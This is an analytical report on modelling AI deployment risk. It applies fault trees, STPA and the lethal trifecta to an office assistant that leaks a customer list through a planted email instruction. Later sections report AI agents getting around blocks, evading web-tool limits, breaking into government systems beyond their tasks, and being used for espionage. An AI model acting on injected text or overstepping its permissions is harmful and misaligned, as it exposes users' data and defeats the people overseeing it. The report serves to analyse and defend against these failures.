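People can trace the links between events only if they can see them, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems nobody can. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, which left part of the core uncovered.

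Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems, *complex interactions* and *tight coupling*. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't observe. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow thought that if a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system's design, though they may be rare.

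Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies this theory to AI and gives the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent for risks that build up gradually. One large sell order, and the automated selling that followed it, erased almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares. Prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour. According to the American regulators' report on the crash, an automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall. The halt worked even though nobody then knew how the trading programs were affecting one another, so slack can protect against chains that no analyst has foreseen. The company could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes, although this would only help if someone looked at the queue.

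Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ought to have had such accidents but mostly didn't. One example was aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving deck in all weathers. The researchers attributed the safety of these *high-reliability organisations* to constant rehearsal, overlapping checks, a habit of reporting mistakes, and giving authority in an emergency to whoever knows most. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Perrow's side replied that overlapping checks themselves add complexity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan also found that there had been a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, despite their apparently excellent safety record.

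A good safety record can't settle this dispute, because it could reflect either safe practice or luck. But neither side would think the company likely to avoid an accident. Its assistant answers within seconds, its managers can't see why the assistant acts as it does, and nobody rehearses for a failure. The safe organisations that the Berkeley researchers studied spend heavily on attentive people, whereas this company bought an assistant so that it would need fewer of them.

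### Bales's polycrisis

Bales applies similar reasoning to a whole society. The polycrisis model consists of three claims:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, from cyberattacks and disinformation to unemployment and concentrated wealth.
- **Interaction.** Together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe.** The total will be large enough to cause or constitute the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

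Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit. The model then leads to three possible endings: a few people or states gain extreme power, society gradually hands its decisions to AI systems, or AI systems seize control from a society too weakened to resist.

Bales's argument depends mostly on the claim that harms interact. Bales mentions some pairs of harms, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to make weapons, but relies mainly on one general mechanism, in which some harms make others worse by eroding society's capacity to respond. The last row of the table above shows the same mechanism on a much smaller scale.

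Bales describes four ways it could happen. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Dealing with one harm could use up the money and staff needed for another, as when Covid peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

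The argument from exhaustion has the firmest evidence because hospital capacity is measurable. But it links two harms only if they draw on the same resources. Cyberattacks on hospitals and a disease outbreak both strain the same nurses, while cyberattacks and falling wages mostly compete only for politicians' attention. The argument about elites works only for harms that the rich can pay to avoid. A private hospital protects its patients from a computer failure at the public one, but it is much less use against an engineered pandemic, so the rich would have good reason to act on some of the worst dangers.

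Harms can also feed back on themselves. In Bales's example, disinformation damages society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. Bales worries most about loops that fade slowly, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the original harm is *h* and each round adds a fraction *r* of the harm from the round before. For *r* below 1, the total is

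h + rh + r²h + … = h / (1 − r)

The loop doubles the harm if *r* is one half and multiplies it by ten if *r* is nine-tenths. If *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. The case for a polycrisis therefore depends heavily on the value of *r*, which nobody has measured.

Bales concedes in several notes that some interactions reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. Governments that use AI well might become more capable. People living through a polycrisis might grow warier of an AI takeover, though Bales doubts this would make up for the lost capacity. Bales sets these possibilities aside because the paper is about scenarios in which things go badly wrong, where the harmful interactions should dominate.

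A chain of harmful events can fairly describe a bad scenario, but it can't show that interactions raise *expected* harm, the measure Bales adopts. Expected harm also depends on the cases that turn out well. Covid, for example, filled the hospitals but also led to vaccines within a year. Bales concludes only that the scenario deserves further study, and this objection doesn't refute such a modest conclusion. The interaction claim is still a hypothesis about how harms could combine, and Bales doesn't estimate how often they would.

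Capacity also erodes more slowly than the event that exposes it unfolds. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) separates slow stresses from the triggers that turn them into crises, and advises financial firms and regulators to pay more attention to the stresses. The stress at the company was a set of file permissions that nobody had reviewed since the assistant was introduced, and the trigger was one email.

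### Event trees, fault trees and bow-ties

Safety engineers have standard ways of drawing such chains, and Touzet and colleagues adapt several of them to AI. An *event tree* runs forward from a starting event. Suppose a hostile message arrives at the company. The analyst asks four questions in order:

1. Does the mail filter stop it?
2. If not, does the assistant ignore the planted sentence?
3. If not, does someone refuse to let the reply go out?
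4. If not, does an alarm alert staff within minutes?

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, but this tree has only five endings, because a "yes" to any of the first three ends the chain of events. The endings are a blocked message, an ignored instruction, a refused reply, a single leak and several weeks of leaks. Nobody at the company checks the replies, so the answer to the third question is always "no". An analyst can then put a probability on each branch.

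An event tree covers only what follows from its starting event, so a tree that begins with a hostile email will not show that an employee connected a personal assistant to the company's bank account.

A *fault tree* works backward from a harm. The analyst writes "a stranger has the customer list" at the top and asks what must have been true immediately before. An AND gate joins conditions that were all necessary, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them would have been enough. The analyst repeats the question for each condition until reaching things the company can check or change. This method can uncover causes that a forward search would miss, but only for harms that someone has thought of. It also handles loops and delays badly.

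A *bow-tie diagram* combines the two around a central event, such as "the assistant obeys a stranger". The left side shows possible causes, including hostile mail, a planted sentence in a public review or a doctored file from a supplier. The right side shows possible results, such as a leaked list, a fraudulent payment or a false message to customers. The analyst draws each barrier across the line it blocks, with prevention on the left and damage control on the right. A manager can then see at once that the company has a mail filter to prevent the event but little to limit the damage except an alarm that takes weeks to go off.

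The diagram can also make barriers look independent when they are not. Suppose one employee reviews the messages that the filter flags and also answers the alarm. The diagram would show two barriers, but both would fail whenever that employee is ill. An analyst has to look for such common causes of failure separately.

### STPA: a controller with a wrong picture

An accident can happen even when every part works as built, as the assistant and the mail server did. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suits such cases because it treats safety as a control problem. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a model of the process's state. If that model is wrong, the controller can give an unsafe command while every part works correctly. At Three Mile Island a valve had broken,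 but the operators cut the water supply because they believed the reactor had too much water.

The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what. Each command could be unsafe in four ways. The office has at least two controllers, since the assistant controls outgoing mail and the managers control the assistant.

| How the command is unsafe | Assistant | Managers |
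|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | Sends the list to a stranger | Give access to every file |
| Nobody gives it when they should | Doesn't flag the hostile message | Never require approval |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Replies before a clerk has confirmed the sender | Add an approval step after the leak |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Keeps forwarding new customers' details | Leave trial permissions in place for a year |

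Last, the analyst works out why a controller might give each unsafe command. In this case, the assistant mistook a stranger's sentence for an order from the company, and the managers believed, based on a few demonstrations, that the assistant obeyed only their staff. The event tree left out the managers' belief because it began when the mail arrived, months after they had decided to grant file access. STPA can include it because it treats granting file access as a command like any other.

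Chin recommends STPA for risks that involve feedback loops and cascades, and traditional techniques for those that follow a straight line. STPA produces a long list of unsafe commands, eight even for this small office. It doesn't rank them by probability, so it could only be half of a risk model for Touzet and colleagues, who want every scenario to lead to an estimate.

### Risk pathways

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions, using event trees to search forward and fault trees to search backward. They describe the result as a *risk pathway* with six elements, starting from the aspects in their taxonomy of AI systems.

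| Element | Meaning | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The ability, knowledge or access where the path begins | It can open files and send mail |
| Source hazard | The danger that this creates directly | It may act on instructions in text it reads |
| Intermediate steps | The states in between | It reads the message and finds the list |
| Propagation operators | How the risk spreads, grows or changes along the way | A stranger exploits the weakness |
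| Terminal hazard | The last stage before the harm | The list leaves in a reply |
| Terminal aspect | Where the harm lands | Customers' privacy |

The paper's worked example resembles the office leak. Someone slips a doctored document into the collection that an AI system consults. Later, during an ordinary query, the system retrieves the document and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The long delay makes this version harder to stop. If the company saved a supplier's price list containing the planted sentence in March, the leak might not occur until June, when an employee asks about prices. Filtering incoming mail would not help by then, so the company would have to check what goes into the collection.

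The propagation operators are the most useful part of the scheme, because an analyst can find new pathways by swapping one operator for another. Under *accrual*, small harms add up, for example if the assistant leaks one customer's address a day. Under *correlation*, many organisations adopt similar models and inherit the same fault. If a thousand firms use the same assistant, an attacker who finds a prompt that exploits the fault at one firm can try it on the other 999.

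Chin describes six catastrophic risks in a shorter form, giving a hazard, an event and a consequence for each. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. A flowchart shows where people could intervene, upstream at the model or downstream at its targets.

The flowchart format suits sudden events. For environmental damage from data centres, Chin finds no single event, because the harm accumulates continuously. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an unstable world and the event is listed as "Could be triggered by any event", which doesn't show where a barrier could go. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one illustration and has no probabilities. The paper also mentions that real risks can combine, as when an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack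 on an autonomous weapons system. None of the six flowcharts includes this composite scenario.

### The office assistant's fault tree

For the office, the harm at the top of the fault tree is that an outsider obtains the customer list through the assistant. Three things have to be true. The assistant must be able to open the list, something must cause it to send the list, and the data must have a way out. The last two can each come about in several ways, so the analyst ends up with six basic conditions:

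- **F**: the assistant can open the customer list
- **T**: text from strangers reaches the assistant
- **M**: the model makes a mistake, such as attaching the wrong file
- **B**: someone has tampered with the model itself
- **E**: the assistant can send email without approval
- **W**: the assistant can open web addresses, which can carry data out

The tree then reduces to one line:

leak = F and (T or M or B) and (E or W)

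Multiplying this out gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 *minimal cut sets*. Each is a set of conditions that together are enough to cause the harm, and removing any one of them blocks that path. The leak in the example came through {F, T, E}.

Published analyses contain the same branches. *MATRA* (2026) draws attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In these trees, an attacker must both manipulate the agent and get data out, though a model error can substitute for the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers the tampered model, which can leak data without receiving any hostile text. It finds strong evidence that such leaks are feasible, but not that they are common.

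The tree shows how many paths each barrier would close. F is in all six cut sets, so removing access to the list would close every path, but it would also stop the assistant from doing much of what the company bought it to do. Blocking strangers' text would close two paths, requiring approval for email would close three, and closing both ways out would close all six.

The managers' ignorance was part of the original account of the leak, but it isn't one of the six conditions, because managers who understood the danger and accepted it could have lost the same list. The ignorance explains why F, T and E were all in place at once and nobody had removed one of them. In a fuller tree, it would appear below several conditions as a common cause.

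### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names the most familiar of these cut sets and warns against combining its three parts: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the office tree, these are F, T, and either E or W. The combination is dangerous because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream and can't reliably tell which to obey. In one of Willison's examples, an email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password resets and then delete them.

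The three conditions aren't strictly sufficient, because somebody also has to attack and the model has to follow the attacker's instructions. Willison leaves out the model's response because nobody can guarantee that it will refuse, and has little faith in products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording the message, and if each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

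Experiments in 2025 supported this pessimism. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had stopped almost all attacks in their original published tests, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, and human contestants beat all 12.

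Newer systems do much better. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of notes, Willison reports a July 2026 test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in "auto mode", in which software rather than the user decides whether to allow an action. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suspects that a malicious software package posing as a routine part of a project could still get through. An analyst can reasonably add "the model obeys" to the cut set as a fourth condition, but the company can't inspect the model's resistance, which may change with the next version.

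Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest of the three to remove, and cutting it off doesn't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing web requests. A planted sentence can still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to get data out.

Even so, an agent can have more channels to the outside than its designers tend to expect, and any one of them is enough to leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general office agent, could by default contact only approved addresses, but researchers got files out through one that belonged to Anthropic itself. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to its own user, but opening such a message could leak data by loading an outside image.

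Wisakanto and colleagues' deeper objection to fault trees for AI is that an AI system can find paths that aren't on the diagram. An attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity, also in Willison's notes, is a small example. The tool blocked the usual ways of opening a protected file, so the model read the file with a different command. An analyst who had drawn the block as a barrier would have been wrong because the model was capable enough to get around it. The office tree is still useful, since it treats the model as a single box and puts the barriers outside it, but the analyst has to revise the tree whenever the assistant gets a new tool or a more capable model.

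### The Rule of Two and what both rules miss

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A**: it processes untrustworthy input
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C**: it changes something or communicates externally

The main difference is in C. The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers the harm an agent can do by changing things, such as deleting files or paying a stranger. Meta's example is an email assistant much like the company's. Its designers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or have a person check each draft unless the recipient is trusted. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, normally by a person who approves its actions.

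Requiring a person's approval may stop few dangerous actions. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with a programming agent, and partway through the session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine permission requests. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. In the invented cost table for the office, the person who approves outgoing files stops eleven leaks in twelve. If that person stopped only 13.6 per cent, about €104,000 of the €120,000 in extra losses would remain. A clerk who checks only outgoing files might do better than a developer who sees requests all day, but the company shouldn't count on eleven in twelve without a test.

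Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice. Willison welcomed it, but later updated his post to object to a diagram that had marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still cause harm if strangers can influence it and it can act. For example, an assistant that answers public questions and posts on the company's website could publish a stranger's lie under the company's name.

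Because the limit applies only within a single session, it leaves another gap. Suppose an assistant keeps a notebook between sessions. On Monday it reads strangers' mail but can't open files, and a sentence planted in the mail can end up in the notebook. On Tuesday it reads no new mail, but it opens files and sends messages. Each session has only two of the properties unless the designers count the notebook as untrustworthy input. The same thing can happen with two assistants if one reads the mail and passes a summary to another that has access to the files.

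Neither rule is meant to prevent harm that occurs without an attacker. An assistant that reads only trusted mail satisfies both rules but can still attach the customer list to the wrong message. This mistake is the cut set {F, M, E} in the office tree, and Meta says its rule doesn't prevent such mistakes.

Hostile text can also do harm without any theft or forbidden action. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), manipulative text in a scientific paper could change the score that a reviewing agent gives it. The company would face the same problem if it asked its assistant to rank suppliers' bids and one supplier had hidden such text in its bid. Even if the assistant had no access to customer data and couldn't send anything, the company could still sign a contract with the wrong supplier.

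## What deployers do not know about the systems they run

The managers' ignorance left all the conditions for the leak in place, so it is as much a part of the scenario as the hostile mail, and an analyst needs to find out why they didn't understand the system. The company could learn some of what it doesn't know by asking the vendor the right question, but other questions have no answer yet.

Developers can't fully explain their own models, and the businesses that deploy them know even less. A system's behaviour can also change when someone alters its tools, settings or underlying model. Tests mostly measure average performance, but harm often comes from rare failures.

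### What developers know and what they pass on

An engineer can assess a power grid by breaking it into generators, lines and breakers, then combining their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no complete blueprint of a network's logic because they set its billions of internal values by fitting them to data. No known component separates orders from quoted text, so an engineer has no component failure rate to use. If the company asked whether its assistant would ever obey a sentence in a supplier's email, a developer could honestly offer only test results.

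Even that would have helped the managers. Developers and security researchers had known about prompt injection for years, so the company could have learned most of what it didn't know. But it might have struggled to find test results for the product it was buying.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty. The gaps were largest for agents that businesses use to automate their work, with 66 per cent of entries empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a published safety report on the agent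 itself. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the tools and memory that the agent's maker has added.

An empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test, because Staufer and colleagues used only public documents and correspondence with the developers, and only four companies replied with substantive comments. A large customer may be able to see test results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm that reads the product's website before buying will probably see little more than the researchers did.

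Vendors also lack some of the relevant information. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as the joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of whom can see all of the other's part. For example, the platform doesn't know whether a customer keeps its client list in the same folder as its invoices, and the customer can't inspect the model. Most agents in the index also run on another company's model, which adds a third party. All three could do their own jobs competently and still not check what happens when a stranger's email reaches that folder.

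### When the system changes

What the company learned in its demonstrations may also be out of date. Wisakanto and colleagues list additional training and new releases among the causes of changes in a model's behaviour, and the customer may not control either. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms in the agent index, selects the model automatically.

Settings matter as much as the model. Breeze requires a person's approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Six of the 30 agents in the index can respond to an event, such as a new email, without human involvement. Suppose the office manager tried the assistant by typing requests and reading the answers, and a colleague later set it to run whenever mail arrived. The company would then be running a system that nobody had tried, even though the product's name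 and the model were the same.

### Averages and rare failures

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured how often models fail at tasks most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. Their 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants within a family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

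Both scores describe the same models, and a deployer who sees only the first will expect too much of them. If errors were independent, a system that was right 97 per cent of the time would complete four tasks in a row without a mistake 89 per cent of the time, but 100 tasks only 5 per cent of the time.

These percentages do not apply directly to the company's own mail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. That makes their exam harder for models than ordinary office work. It also tests single answers rather than agents. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which is a reason to worry more about scanned invoices than typed ones.

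A few demonstrations give much weaker evidence than 544 prompts. If the assistant handled 20 messages out of 20 correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 14 per cent, since a system with that error rate has a 5 per cent chance of handling 20 in a row correctly. Lowering that limit to one error in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Even then, if the trials used only ordinary invoices, they would not test how the assistant handles planted instructions. The average error rate hardly matters for this hazard, because an attacker chooses the input on which the system fails.

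### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

When deployers don't fully understand a system, they contribute to harm mainly by giving it overly broad permissions, misreading warnings and noticing the harm late. All three happened in 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm whose trading software used no modern AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in an order it issued against the firm in October 2013.

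Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept buying and selling.

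The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control, so the software could spend billions. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the losses began, the engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

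A written rule requiring a second technician to check each installation might have prevented the entire loss. The case also shows why an off switch is less useful to people who misunderstand the system. Knight's engineers intervened quickly, but they made things worse because they had misunderstood the problem. The company with the assistant could make a similar mistake if it blamed the leak on its mail filter and spent a week replacing the filter while the assistant kept answering strangers.

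### The Medicare portal

Staff at Knight could see within minutes that something was wrong. But when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, nobody noticed for weeks. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

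| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard | 92 |

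OpenAI knew from the start that the agent lacked the usual safeguards, but it learned of the break-in only through a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The failed attempt on the health institute could have served as a warning only if someone or something had been watching the run at the time. In STPA terms (the control analysis described earlier), the controller had no feedback.

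OpenAI knew about the incident by 12 August but waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to write, and then sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but not this delay. On 6 October OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

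Services Australia, for its part, didn't know that its portal had the flaw. The flaw already existed, and a human intruder could also have used it. The breach needed both the flaw and an agent that would exploit it to answer a research question.

The effects seem to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government also said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. An intruder who can run instructions on a server may be able to do much more than this one did, so the limited damage is weak evidence of how well the safeguards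 worked.

The number of agencies involved also grew. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), referred to unauthorised access to government websites, in the plural. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

### Anthropic's October report

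Anthropic found milder cases when it searched its own records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four categories. Anthropic's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website (an invented tip to a police department), got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

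As with Google's Antigravity, the models got around limits that an analyst would have drawn as barriers. Anthropic did not know how its models would behave when they met such a limit, and a list of their permissions would not have shown this.

In July 2026, Anthropic began the review that uncovered most of the cases, and it was still working through more records when it published its report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It judged the real-world impact minimal and had found nothing in this review as serious as the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. Rijo notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers can't work out how often such actions happen.

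Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new blocking software works reliably. This restriction works even if the company's understanding of its models doesn't improve, but for now Anthropic can't use these evaluations to grade Claude on tasks that need the live web.

### Experience, monitoring and complacency

These gaps in knowledge may be temporary, because deployers learn from use, records accumulate, and software can search those records for trouble. Anthropic's earlier investigation gives this view some of its best support. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, or logs of what the company's models did, which is more than any human staff could have read. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access,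 and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four break-ins Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

But Anthropic began the search only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins but missed a fourth, from January, because it had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator.

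All four happened in tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A wrong belief about a system can also mislead the search for its failures, because the searchers use that belief to decide where to look. The wider search worked because it didn't rely on that assumption and covered almost everything.

Anthropic's new blocking software stopped every case in the October report, according to Rijo. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases. A harder test would use kinds of workaround that the software's designers had not seen.

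Ordinary customers may not have the records. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. For many of the business agents, they couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

People who monitor an automatic system that usually works can come to check it less and miss its failures, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught 82 per cent of them when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People who only had to watch the gauges did much better, so the problem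 came from dividing attention between jobs.

An office clerk who handles customers all day and glances at the assistant's outgoing mail is in the first situation. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. So after months without an incident, the managers would be more confident and the clerk would have less reason to check the mail, but the assistant would be no more resistant to a planted sentence.

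The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. If a system rarely fails, a sensible person checks it rarely, and will miss some failures even while dividing their attention as well as possible. This is a fair defence of the clerk, but the barrier is still weak, because a clerk who reasonably opens one outgoing message in ten will let nine leaks in ten through.

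Experience helps more when it includes failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners inspect.

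The company could test its own assistant every few weeks, without telling the clerk when, by sending it a planted sentence that asks for a dummy customer list. The company would learn whether the assistant obeys and whether anyone notices. It would need to vary the wording and repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model or a colleague connected a new tool.

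## Autonomous AI and malicious software

The office leak began with one sentence in an email. The company's grid also includes malicious software, or *malware*, which can do damage without an AI system but can often do more with one.

### What malware does and what autonomy changes

Malware can get into a computer through, for example, a software flaw, a stolen password or an attachment that an employee opens. It may then spread to other machines before it steals or damages something. A *worm* is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

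These worms exploited flaws that their creators chose in advance, so computer owners could stop the spread by fixing those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off that attackers used to face. Skilled hackers could tailor an attack to one network, but this was expensive, so they picked valuable targets. A worm could attack everyone cheaply, but it failed wherever its built-in methods didn't fit. An agent can study each machine and try something else when its first attempt fails. This makes tailored attacks cheap, so small companies can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack.

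AI can also make attacks faster. Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). An alarm that takes weeks, like the one at the company with the assistant, would come too late to stop such an attack.

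Attackers also need less skill. Anthropic concluded from misuse it disrupted up to August 2026 that AI has removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers once had over lone criminals, CyberScoop reports. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing attack code. In an earlier study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI tools rather than for technical ability. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic could study only the users it caught, so the share may differ among criminals who escape notice or use other models.

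The public tally *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 that involved AI or probably did. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. Because these are counts of published reports, some of the increase could come from greater press interest. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

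AI and malicious software can combine in three ways. Criminals can direct an agent, malware can use an AI system already on the victim's machine, or an agent can break into a system without anyone ordering it to.

### Criminals who direct an agent

The best-documented case of criminals directing an agent is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

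Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take. The group mostly used standard, freely available security tools.

Outside experts doubted how autonomous the operation was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had probably inflated the AI's independence and played down the human role. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes similar doubts. Both sides can be partly right, because Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which measure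 activity. A person who spends ten minutes deciding whether to attack adds little activity, even though the attack depends on that decision.

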